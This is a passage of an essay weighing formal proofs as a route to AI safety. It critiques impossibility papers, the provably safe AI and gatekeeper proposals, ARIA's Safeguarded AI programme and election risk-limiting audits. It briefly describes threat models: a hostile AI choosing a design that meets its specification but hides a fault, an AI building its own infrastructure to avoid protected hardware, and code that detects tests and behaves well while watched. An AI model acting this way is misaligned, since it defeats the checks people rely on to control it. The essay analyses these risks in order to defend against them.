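If M stops on w, N is a correct counter, though a slower one. If M runs forever on w, N never reaches step 3, so it never outputs a winner. An algorithm that could decide whether any given counter is correct could therefore also decide whether M stops on w, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every M and w.

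The theorem still allows someone to prove that C is correct, as the earlier proof did for one vote counter. It also allows an algorithm that sometimes answers "don't know" but is never wrong. An electoral authority can refuse any counter that arrives without a proof, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. This is practical because checking a finished proof is easy. Programmers who know about this rule can avoid constructions like N, which someone would write only to demonstrate a point. However, the authority will turn away some correct programs that nobody has managed to prove correct.

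### Four impossibility papers about AI

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 draw much stronger conclusions about AI models, and each means something different by "safe".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) allows safety to be any property that Rice's theorem covers, so no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it is safe. The paper then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its next change to itself will preserve its safety. It concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, so no AI with abilities as broad as a person's could have one.

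That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose "safe" means that a program always gives an answer, and each update adds one to every answer, except that an answer of 0 becomes an endless loop. This update rule meets the theorem's conditions, because it makes a program that answers 0 unsafe. But a program that starts by answering 1 to everything will answer 2 after the first update, then 3, and so on. It never stops changing, and induction proves that every version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that people can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. A developer who wanted a proof would restrict the changes a system can make to itself, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply in that case.

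Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, defines safety more narrowly, counting a single output as safe if it obeys a formal policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan proves that above some threshold n, no sound set of axioms can prove of any particular case that it "obeys the policy and has complexity above n". If the axioms could prove this, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find such a case and print it, so the case would have low complexity after all.

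Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all the safe cases of high complexity. But the only difficulty is proving that a case is complex, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible. For example, if the policy is that a car must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, a verifier only has to compare two numbers, however random the rest of the camera image is. Hasan's remedy, attaching a proof to each output, assumes that such proofs exist.

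*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, as the paper defines those terms. A safe system never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know". People trust a system if they assume it is safe, and a system is generally intelligent if it can solve every problem that people can provably solve. The simplest version of the proof uses a program that asks the system whether this same program always stops. The program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out, but the system itself can't say so.

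This theorem is correct, and Panigrahy and Sharan point out that it does not apply under looser definitions. It shows that the system cannot solve certain puzzles built around the system itself, though a second system could solve the one above. This limit on the system's abilities gives no reason to think that its safety is unprovable.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) sets the strictest standard, that a system produces no harmful output on any input. Checking that a system meets this standard can be as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. A formula with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10^30 combinations of values to check, and no known method is fast for all formulas. So some systems are probably very hard to check, though a given system may not be.

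Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a powerful AI would seek out dangerous inputs, but this confuses the worst input with the worst system. A proof of safety already covers the worst input. The theorem is about the system that is hardest to check, and designers have some choice over which system they build. They have much less choice when they train a neural network than when they write a program. This is a serious practical obstacle, but the theorem doesn't show that it is permanent.

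Yao also claims, but does not show, that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of all possible networks, so that training would almost never find one. Yao argues that a small change to a safe network can always reduce its safety margin. But Yao also says that the margin changes continuously, so a network with margin to spare stays safe under every small enough change, and the safe networks around it have a volume above zero. In Yao's simulation, which used simpler policies, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) fell below the hazard threshold. Random sampling would almost certainly have found none if such policies had zero volume.

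### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in the 1988 article *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a running computer is a physical cause with physical effects, and deduction alone can't establish how physical things will behave. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

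A proof about software doesn't stop stray particles from occasionally flipping a digit stored in the computer's memory. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, quotes an estimate by the mathematician Thomas Hales that a 77-hour calculation using 64 gigabytes of memory would have about 40 such errors at sea level. The rate in Denver, a mile up, is about three times the rate in Boston.

Ten researchers answered Fetzer in a letter, printed with his response under the heading *Editorial Process Verification* in March 1989. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he was attacking a claim nobody in their field made. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's founders, had made it. He also denied having called verification useless, arguing only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a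 machine will do. Both sides agreed that a proof doesn't guarantee the behaviour of hardware.

Thirty years later, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refuted in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify a real program. A specification can be so empty that every program satisfies it, and proving that a program meets it then takes a single step. But such a proof gives no information about what the machine will do.

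Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that people who verify a security design typically assume that the encryption is unbreakable. Somebody has to deal with every such assumption, but not necessarily by proving it. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, test chips at high temperatures, or run a model and the real program on the same inputs. This empirical evidence can't give certainty, but people already rely on the same kind for bridges.

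### The VIPER microprocessor

The difference between a chip and its description was the subject of a commercial dispute in Britain. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft, reactor control and weapons. Its researchers distrusted commercial chips because manufacturers documented them imprecisely and changed designs while the chips were on sale. Cullyer wrote in *Hardware integrity* that the aim was to make chips that "can be proved to be functionally correct", and that VIPER was the first.

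The designers described the VIPER microprocessor at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the individual logic gates. The plan was to prove that each level matched the next. Researchers completed machine-assisted proofs for some of the steps but never for the whole chain. MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* cites reports from 1987 to 1990 with cautious titles. Two by Avra Cohn at Cambridge are subtitled "The First Level" and "The Second Level", and a later American report has "Partial Verification" in its title.

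Teknis, an Australian company, was using VIPER in a control system for railway signals and crossings. According to a news report that Windley (1990) passed on to a mailing list, Teknis threatened legal action for misrepresentation against both the Ministry of Defence and Charter Technologies, which sold the technology under licence. In June 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the consequences of the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability, and the minister replied that he had nothing to add (Hansard, 1991). Charter sued the ministry but went into liquidation before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on what it meant to call VIPER "proved".

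The VIPER dispute was largely about missing proofs, which more work could have supplied, although people sometimes cite it in support of Fetzer. The gap Fetzer pointed to, between the description of the gates and the silicon, would have remained even if those proofs had been completed. Cohn stressed that people can prove things about descriptions of a chip, but not about the chip itself or its designers' intentions.

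### Specifications that people disagree about

Even when the hardware is perfect, a proof can't show that a program does what people intended. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal. Somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof can check the translation. They also thought that the specifications of real systems were too long and changed too often. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill.

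One reader, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), agreed after ten years of writing statistical software. The reader distinguished mistakes in the code from mistakes in the specification, and could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. That is one person's memory, and the hundreds of bugs that Anthropic's proof attempts exposed are better evidence that proofs can be useful. But those proofs were about crashes, which nearly everyone agrees are bad.

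Some goals conflict with each other, as they do in elections. Some voters want to be able to prove that a machine changed their vote, while others want it to be impossible for anyone to prove how they voted, because such proof would let people sell their votes or let employers pressure them. No system can fully satisfy both groups, so somebody has to choose a compromise before anyone can prove that a system achieves it.

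Yao turns this into a theorem. If a behaviour is unsafe whenever any affected person considers it unsafe, each new person can only lengthen the list of unsafe behaviours, and eventually no safe behaviour may be left. The theorem is true, but its definition of "unsafe" gives every affected person a veto. Legislatures compromise instead, and their compromises can be precise, like the 0.1% limit in the draft Swiss rules for internet voting. But people who reject a compromise have no reason to be reassured by a proof that a system conforms to it.

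People also adapt to rules. Suppose the law caps political donations at $1,000 per person, and a program provably rejects anything larger. A rich donor can give $1,000 to each of fifty friends, who then donate it. The program has met its specification on every input, and the donor has still given $50,000. The legislature can ban this too, but the donor will look for another way. The modeller could rule out every such trick in advance only by predicting how people who have read the model would behave.

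A governance system's aims also change. The Census Bureau's privacy theorem is as true as it was in 2021, but the government no longer allows the noise it depends on.

Yao goes further and argues that machine learning makes specification impossible in principle. On this view, people train AI models because they can't write down all the rules for a task, so they can't write down what it means to do the task safely either. The argument holds only if defining safety requires writing down all of those rules. "No command from the AI model opens this valve above a set pressure" is one short rule, and engineers wouldn't need to define good judgement to prove that a controller enforces it, though the proof would cover only the valve.

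### Mistakes in proofs

Mathematicians sometimes publish wrong proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues used such cases to argue that a proof alone doesn't make a theorem believable. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use the result elsewhere. They concluded that program verification was bound to fail because a proof about software is long and dull, and "Nobody is ever going to read it."

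They also feared that people would believe in it, because engineers who think a system can't fail tend to remove its backups, so when it does fail, the failure is massive. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had already decided not to provide special handling for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any.

Nobody knows how often published proofs are wrong. Gwern collected the available evidence and found mostly anecdotes. The mathematician Ralph Boas, who had edited a reviewing journal, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport reported a colleague's guess of one error in 333. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, probably in part because people disagree about what counts as an error.

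The anecdotes suggest that a wrong proof often has a true conclusion. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the mistakes. She couldn't repair one late paper, but the rest needed no major changes to their theorems. This is less reassuring for a voting system or an encryption scheme, because attackers look for the cases in which a flawed security proof has a false conclusion, as happened with OCB2.

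Machine checking has resolved much of the worry about unread proofs. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verification was impossible, but a computer can now check a proof's steps so that nobody has to read them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem itself. The bug studies showed that errors in the steps have become very rare, but definitions and specifications still need the slow, social checking that De Millo and colleagues described. Their warning about backups also still applies, since a machine-checked proof is even easier to over-trust.

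### Allowing for a wrong argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the chance of a mistake in an estimate of risk. Let X be the event that the harm occurs and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the chance of harm if its own argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 100 chance of harm if it does. The overall risk is

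0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
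| Zero ("proved impossible") | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a low number as an overall risk, so lowering the reported figure further makes no difference.

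The formula's weakness is that someone has to guess the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available. For the chance of a flaw, they cite a study of retracted biomedical papers, which is a crude guide to proofs about software. It estimated that journals would retract between one and ten papers in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They have no comparable data for the risk if the argument is flawed, and the overall figure depends just as much on that risk. Although a flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than reported, almost any other value is higher when the reported risk is one in a billion.

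A sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric. Suppose the theory, model and calculation each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and an error in any of them means a one in 100 risk of harm. The overall risk from these errors is then about three in 100,000. A machine-checked proof that removed every calculation error would reduce it to about two in 100,000, because the proof takes the theory and the model as given.

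A second argument can help much more. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers from the first row of the table, the overall risk falls to about one in 90 million. But the arguments have to be independent. Two proofs that rely on the same description of a processor are not, because neither applies if that description is wrong.

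## Proposals to require safety proofs for powerful AI

Some researchers want to require proof before powerful AI can act at all. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) observe that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They want to build that limit into chips, laboratories and weapons, so that an AI trying to cause harm could not run the equipment it needed.

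### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that has an AI design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. They would require safeguards at every stage. The design program would release an output only with a proof that it was safe for people, the chips in the data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA machine and the drones would each need their own proof before starting.

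Each machine would follow the same routine:

1. Somebody, possibly an AI, sends the machine a request, along with a proof that carrying it out satisfies the machine's specification.
2. A checker inside the machine goes through the proof.
3. If every step is valid and the theorem is the one the specification calls for, the machine carries out the request.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

When the request is a program, the package is called proof-carrying code. George Necula proposed this in the 1990s for modest properties, such as a program never treating a piece of text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to physical actions. The checker would sit in hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. They also want provable rules for changing the rules, which might set out a voting procedure like the one Beanstalk's attacker followed.

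Some of their suggestions need only a short specification. A chip could block an AI model from running after a certain date or outside a certain area. It could also require a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by ceasing to issue more. But these rules rely on the chip having the correct time or location. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and tamper detection among the problems researchers still have to solve.

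Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug regulation, where a company has to prove to officials that a medicine is safe before selling it. But drug companies prove this with clinical trials, which is proof in the legal and statistical senses. The scheme calls for theorems, and for hardware that enforces them without relying on an official.

### Why a proof from an untrusted AI can be trusted

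Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. A written proof is a string of symbols. With only two possible symbols for each position, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible strings of length 100, and very few of them would prove anything useful. To show how simple checking can be, Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Metamath proof checker that takes about 300 lines of Python and can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

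Proponents expect AI to make the search for proofs manageable by splitting them into parts. If a 100-bit proof breaks into two halves that can be found separately, the number of strings to search falls from 2^100 to 2^50 + 2^50, or about two quadrillion.

The checker, like the kernel of a proof assistant, rejects an invalid step regardless of who wrote it, so the AI's motives don't matter. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. People would stay in charge of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete.

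A hostile AI could still choose any action that satisfies the specification. Suppose a thousand designs for a water pump meet the official requirements, and one of them has a fault that the requirements don't mention. An honest engineer would probably not pick that one, but an AI trying to make the pump fail would look for it, and its proof that the design meets the requirements would be valid. The specification therefore has to be more complete for an AI that people trust less.

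Today's leading AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models too messy inside to verify easily, so they would apply the proof to ordinary code instead. They expect neural networks to discover useful methods and other AI systems to extract those methods and rewrite them as code. They concede that an AI may have to match human intelligence before it can put all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers fear that would be too late. Their alternative is to have a different AI study the network from outside.

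### Is it the only way?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that only proof can guarantee control. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his more famous incompleteness theorems. It states that whatever is true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from them. They reason that, because a computer has only finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

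A failure can exist, however, without anyone being able to find it. If a door opens to a secret 128-bit number, nobody can prove that a stranger will never open it, because the stranger might guess the number. But the chance is about one in 3 × 10^38 per guess, so the door is secure for practical purposes.

Many of the proposed machines would check cryptographic signatures before acting, so they would depend on this kind of security. Cryptographers assume that forging those signatures is too hard, an assumption similar to the one SIKE's designers made. Nobody has proved that an AI couldn't find a fast way to forge them.

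A system can also meet its specification and still be insecure. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also repeat a claim that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. Even with a code that easy to guess, a lock that opened only to the correct code would have met its specification.

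### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro published in 2024 with David Dalrymple and more than a dozen other researchers, presents a more general framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or another checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification, according to the world model.

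This allows for probabilities. For an action a, the verifier might have to show that

P(harm | a) − P(harm | nothing done) ≤ ε

where the probabilities come from the world model and ε is the largest added risk that society will accept.

One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that must keep the risk of harmful uses below a conservative bound. Suppose the bound is one in a million and a customer orders a sequence.

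The world model would have to describe which proteins the DNA sequence encodes, whether they could form part of a virus or a toxin, how such a virus might spread, and how likely the customer is to misuse the DNA. Biologists don't know most of this exactly, so the model can contain ranges. If they can say only that a virus's chance of spreading between people is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, a cautious verifier has to use 20%.

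The specification has to define harm. Killing people obviously counts, but someone has to decide whether to include a virus that kills only wheat, or one that researchers need to make a vaccine.

The verifier then combines the two. If the model gives a risk of three in ten million with the order and one in ten million without it, the added risk is two in ten million. That is below the limit of one in a million, so the machine prints the DNA. If ignorance about the virus pushes the upper estimate above the limit, the machine does not print it, even though the sequence may be harmless. A very cautious model would probably block a lot of useful research.

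The bound also applies to each order separately. If a million orders a year each carried an independent one in a million risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 63%. The bound also holds only if the model is correct. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, a one in 1,000 chance that the model's biology is wrong, with a one in 100 chance of harm if it is, contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which alone is ten times the bound.

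The framework doesn't treat every guarantee as equally strong. It grades the three parts on separate scales, which run roughly as follows.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or an opaque simulator learned from data | A probabilistic model that experts have audited | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Examples of good and bad results | A precise rule for one use | A full account of what people want |
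| Verifier | Tests | Estimates that approach the true value with more computing | A proof of the bound |

A system can get the highest rating for its verifier and a very low one for its world model. People who hear it called "provably safe" would learn about the verifier's rating but probably not the world model's.

### Objections from physics and biology

Critics of both proposals point out that nobody has a proof of this kind for any physical machine in use. If manufacturers could prove that a drone would never injure anyone, they would have done so already, because the proof would be so valuable. The nearest examples are much narrower. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check for flaws in software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but not to prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis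 attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Omohundro accepts that the rarity of such proofs is some evidence that they are difficult, but argues that AI is changing both how much they are needed and how much effort they take. He cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. The proofs that AI models wrote in 2026 show that he was right about software.

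The critics also argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to deduce what a machine or a virus will do. Omohundro replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Engineers have models of fluids, metals and circuits, and some scientists are now writing such models in Lean.

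I think he may well be right about the fundamental laws, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Scientists predict how water freezes under pressure by using approximations that they choose and correct by experiment, not by starting from quantum field theory. A proof that relies on an approximation is only as good as those experiments. An enemy may also interfere with the conditions under which the approximation works, for example by tampering with a beam's steel at the mill so that the engineer's model of the beam is no help.

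Even with complete laws, a prediction requires data about the initial state. In 2022, a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a very simple cell, which contained about two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes and still not show what the brain would do next.

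Supporters answer that nobody needs to simulate a whole person. A DNA machine could have a narrower specification, that it never makes certain known pathogens, and its designers could choose parts that are easy to reason about. Verification researchers give the same answer to Rice's theorem, and it works equally well here. But proving this narrower claim would no longer show that the machine is harmless. The proof wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list, or a customer who orders half a genome from each of two companies and joins the halves.

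One programmer in the debate distinguished between proving that a program resists attack and proving that it can't harm anything else. The first requires considering every input the program might receive. The second also requires knowing how everything the program touches will react. Even an ordinary series of requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a remote database, and a proof that ruled this out would require a model of the database that included the bug.

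Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will help with the modelling as well as the proofs. The critics doubt that it will do so in time. They note that people have already put millions of hours into modelling physics and biology, and that an AI as good as a human expert would only add more hours of the same work. Since then, AI has become very good at proofs, but its descriptions of systems such as etcd and ZooKeeper have often failed to match the real code, and software is much easier to describe than a virus.

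Finally, a buyer needs to know that the proof describes the machine that was delivered, which could have an extra wire or a faulty part even if the proof is correct. A customer using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. The critics conclude that proofs about physical systems would need to be backed by continual inspections, which AI companies might refuse and which could themselves create security risks.

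### Locks, and the people around them

A mechanical lock seems a much easier target than a virus because it has a few moving parts and engineers understand metal well. Tegmark and Omohundro include locks among the hardware that a theory of provable machines should cover. But a proof that a lock can't be picked depends on what "pick" means. If it means opening the lock with thin tools through the keyhole, the proof has to cover every tool that fits, every force it can apply, and every position of the pins allowed by manufacturing tolerances. That might be possible for a simple enough design.

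But burglars also strike a special key with a hammer, drill out the cylinder, or copy a key from a photograph. A theorem can protect the house only if its definitions cover these methods, which means describing drills, cameras and the owner's habits. A specification that forbids any entry without the owner's consent also has to cover the windows.

Safety engineers conclude from cases like this that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, and not of a component. Tegmark and Omohundro praise Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook that takes this approach. They conclude that the whole system, including its laws and institutions, needs formal models, and they list "provably compliant governance" as an open problem. Their critics conclude that much of the system can't have such models, so people should not expect proof to provide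 most of the safety. I find the critics more convincing, because voters, officials and burglars change their behaviour when the rules change.

In the debate, Omohundro said he wants to secure the infrastructure around a superhuman AI so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably can't violate stated criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. This is a smaller goal than proving that the AI itself behaves well, and it is much closer to what cryptographers already do.

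Someone replied that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure by building its own, perhaps underground. Omohundro agreed this was potentially a huge problem. His preferred future requires every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the most dangerous period is the one before it exists. So even if all the mathematics worked, somebody would have to persuade or compel every country and company with powerful computers to adopt that infrastructure.

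### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid guarantee.

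Part of the money was for training specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools, but the programme abandoned this part in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the skills ARIA had been about to pay for. The application deadline was close, and he thought it more likely than not that no team would win, so he agreed when a colleague suggested stopping.

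The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people check them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over their own wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. An American military programme called HACMS set an encouraging precedent. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

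Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirmed the change in a new thesis in May 2026. The programme is moving £18 million from training AI systems to building tools. According to the thesis, international agreement on a gatekeeper system has also become less likely to come in time, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA stopped training its own AI systems because other people's were improving so quickly, but it lowered its hopes for gatekeepers because of political obstacles that better theorem provers can't remove.

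The goal of the thesis is still to prove properties of neural networks that control physical equipment. One method is to look for a certificate, a small mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In a simple case, this can work without anyone understanding the network.

Suppose a network controls the pressure in a tank. Let x be the difference from the target pressure, in bars. Every second, half of the difference disappears by itself, and the network can add or remove up to 1 bar, so

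next x = x/2 + u, with u between −1 and 1.

The tank bursts if x goes above 2.4. The certificate is the claim that x always stays between −2 and 2. If x is in that range now, half of it is between −1 and 1, and adding u gives a result between −2 and 2. So if the pressure starts in the range, it stays there, whatever the network does. The invariant for the vote counter relies on the same kind of argument. For complicated equipment, AI can search for the certificate, and a small checker can confirm it.

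Now suppose the valve is dirty, and only 40% of the difference disappears each second. If x starts at 2 and 1 bar is added every second, x rises to 2.2, 2.32, 2.39 and then 2.44, and the tank bursts in the fourth second. The certificate was a correct proof about an equation that did not describe this tank. ARIA's plans include monitors that compare measurements with the model while the equipment is running, and backup controllers that can take over. In this case, a monitor could detect in the first second that the pressure was outside its proven range.

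Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which they have to be able to understand. Because affected people may disagree about acceptable risks, the thesis includes research on how to combine their preferences. It also addresses the critics' question of how anyone can tell which machine a proof describes. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs good reason to believe that it describes the product on sale. Ammann concludes that a proof has value only in proportion to "the set of parties willing to act on it". A gatekeeper with a perfect proof may be required in one country and still not stop a dangerous AI from running in another country that ignores it.

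Meanwhile the programme has taken on problems much closer to ordinary software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that received ARIA funding in 2026. The project is building verified software for running language models in data centres, where one chip may handle questions from many customers at once. A proof could show that one customer's data never leaks to another through the software, or that nobody can bring the service down with a malicious request. It would not show whether the language model's answers were true, harmless or wise.

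### How specialists rank formal verification

Other researchers have set similarly limited aims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that people can't monitor everything AI agents do, and that proofs can remove whole classes of weaknesses at once. It expects AI-written code to make such proofs affordable, but says that verification can't eliminate all risks. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

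*Expert Survey* (2025) suggests that specialists see more immediate promise in practical evaluation and monitoring than in theory. In the survey, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for tractability, meaning how readily more work would bring progress. Multiplying the two ratings gave each area a promise score of up to 25. Forecasting what AI will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities.

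The scoring method explains part of this. It multiplies importance by tractability, so an area rated 5 for importance but 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while one rated 4 for both gets 16. Someone who agreed with Tegmark and Omohundro that proof was the most important goal could still have given it a low score in 2025 because it seemed too difficult. The survey also came before AI models were writing millions of lines of proofs, so the same people might now rate proofs about software as more tractable. They would have less reason to raise their ratings for proofs that cover viruses, voters or foreign governments.

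## Random audits that limit the chance of a wrong result

Officials can make a provable statement about a particular election by drawing some of its paper ballots at random and reading them. The mathematics only has to describe the draw, and a fair draw has known probabilities. Nobody can prove a theorem about everything that happens in an election, because its millions of voters, thousands of machines and temporary staff don't behave with known probabilities.

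### Checking the result instead of the software

Software independence, a term that Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed, makes this possible. It means that if faulty software changes the winner, people can find out. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all of the software. The system fails if the attacker could then change the winner without leaving evidence. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails, while a scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the paper without the scanner.

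Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He doubts that testing the system can replace checking the results, because malicious code might detect a test and run correctly until it ends. In a stronger form of software independence, officials can also correct a wrong outcome without holding another election, for example by counting paper ballots by hand.

The definition of software independence concerns what people could detect, so an election can meet it even if nobody checks the ballots. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a risk-limiting audit, which does check them, as an "intelligent" recount because it can stop early when the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is right. The risk limit caps the chance that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand, whatever caused the error. The audit can change the outcome only after a full hand count,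 so an unlucky sample can't overturn a correct result.

### The BRAVO test

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) presents a simple way to run such an audit. Suppose the machines report that A beat B by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%.

1. Start with a number T equal to 1.
2. Draw one ballot at random from all the ballots, read it and put it back.
3. If the vote is for A, multiply T by 2 × 0.55, which is 1.1. If it is for B, multiply T by 2 × 0.45, which is 0.9. Otherwise leave T alone.
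4. If T has reached 20, which is 1 divided by 5%, accept the result and stop. If not, go back to step 2. Officials may give up at any point and count every ballot by hand.

T is how many times more likely the sample would be if A really had 55% of the votes than if the contest were a tie. If the first 32 ballots are all for A, T reaches 21.1 and the audit ends. A more typical sample might have 330 votes for A and 270 for B, which brings T to 20.2.

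To see why this respects the risk limit, suppose the contest was a tie. The next vote is equally likely to be for A or B, so on average it multiplies T by ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1. T then changes like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets, never goes into debt and stops on reaching $20. Fair bets keep the gambler's average wealth at $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than one in 20, those wins alone would push the average above $1. The chance is therefore at most one in 20, or 5%, however long the game lasts. Stark (2022) proves the general version in *ALPHA*, using an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

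If A actually lost, fewer than half of these votes are for A, so the bets are unfavourable and T is even less likely to reach 20 than in a tie, which is the worst case. The proof doesn't depend on why the machines were wrong, so the limit is the same for a bug, a lost memory card or a hacker.

Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the average number of ballots the test needs when the reported shares are right. With two candidates, a risk limit α and a reported share s for the winner, it is roughly

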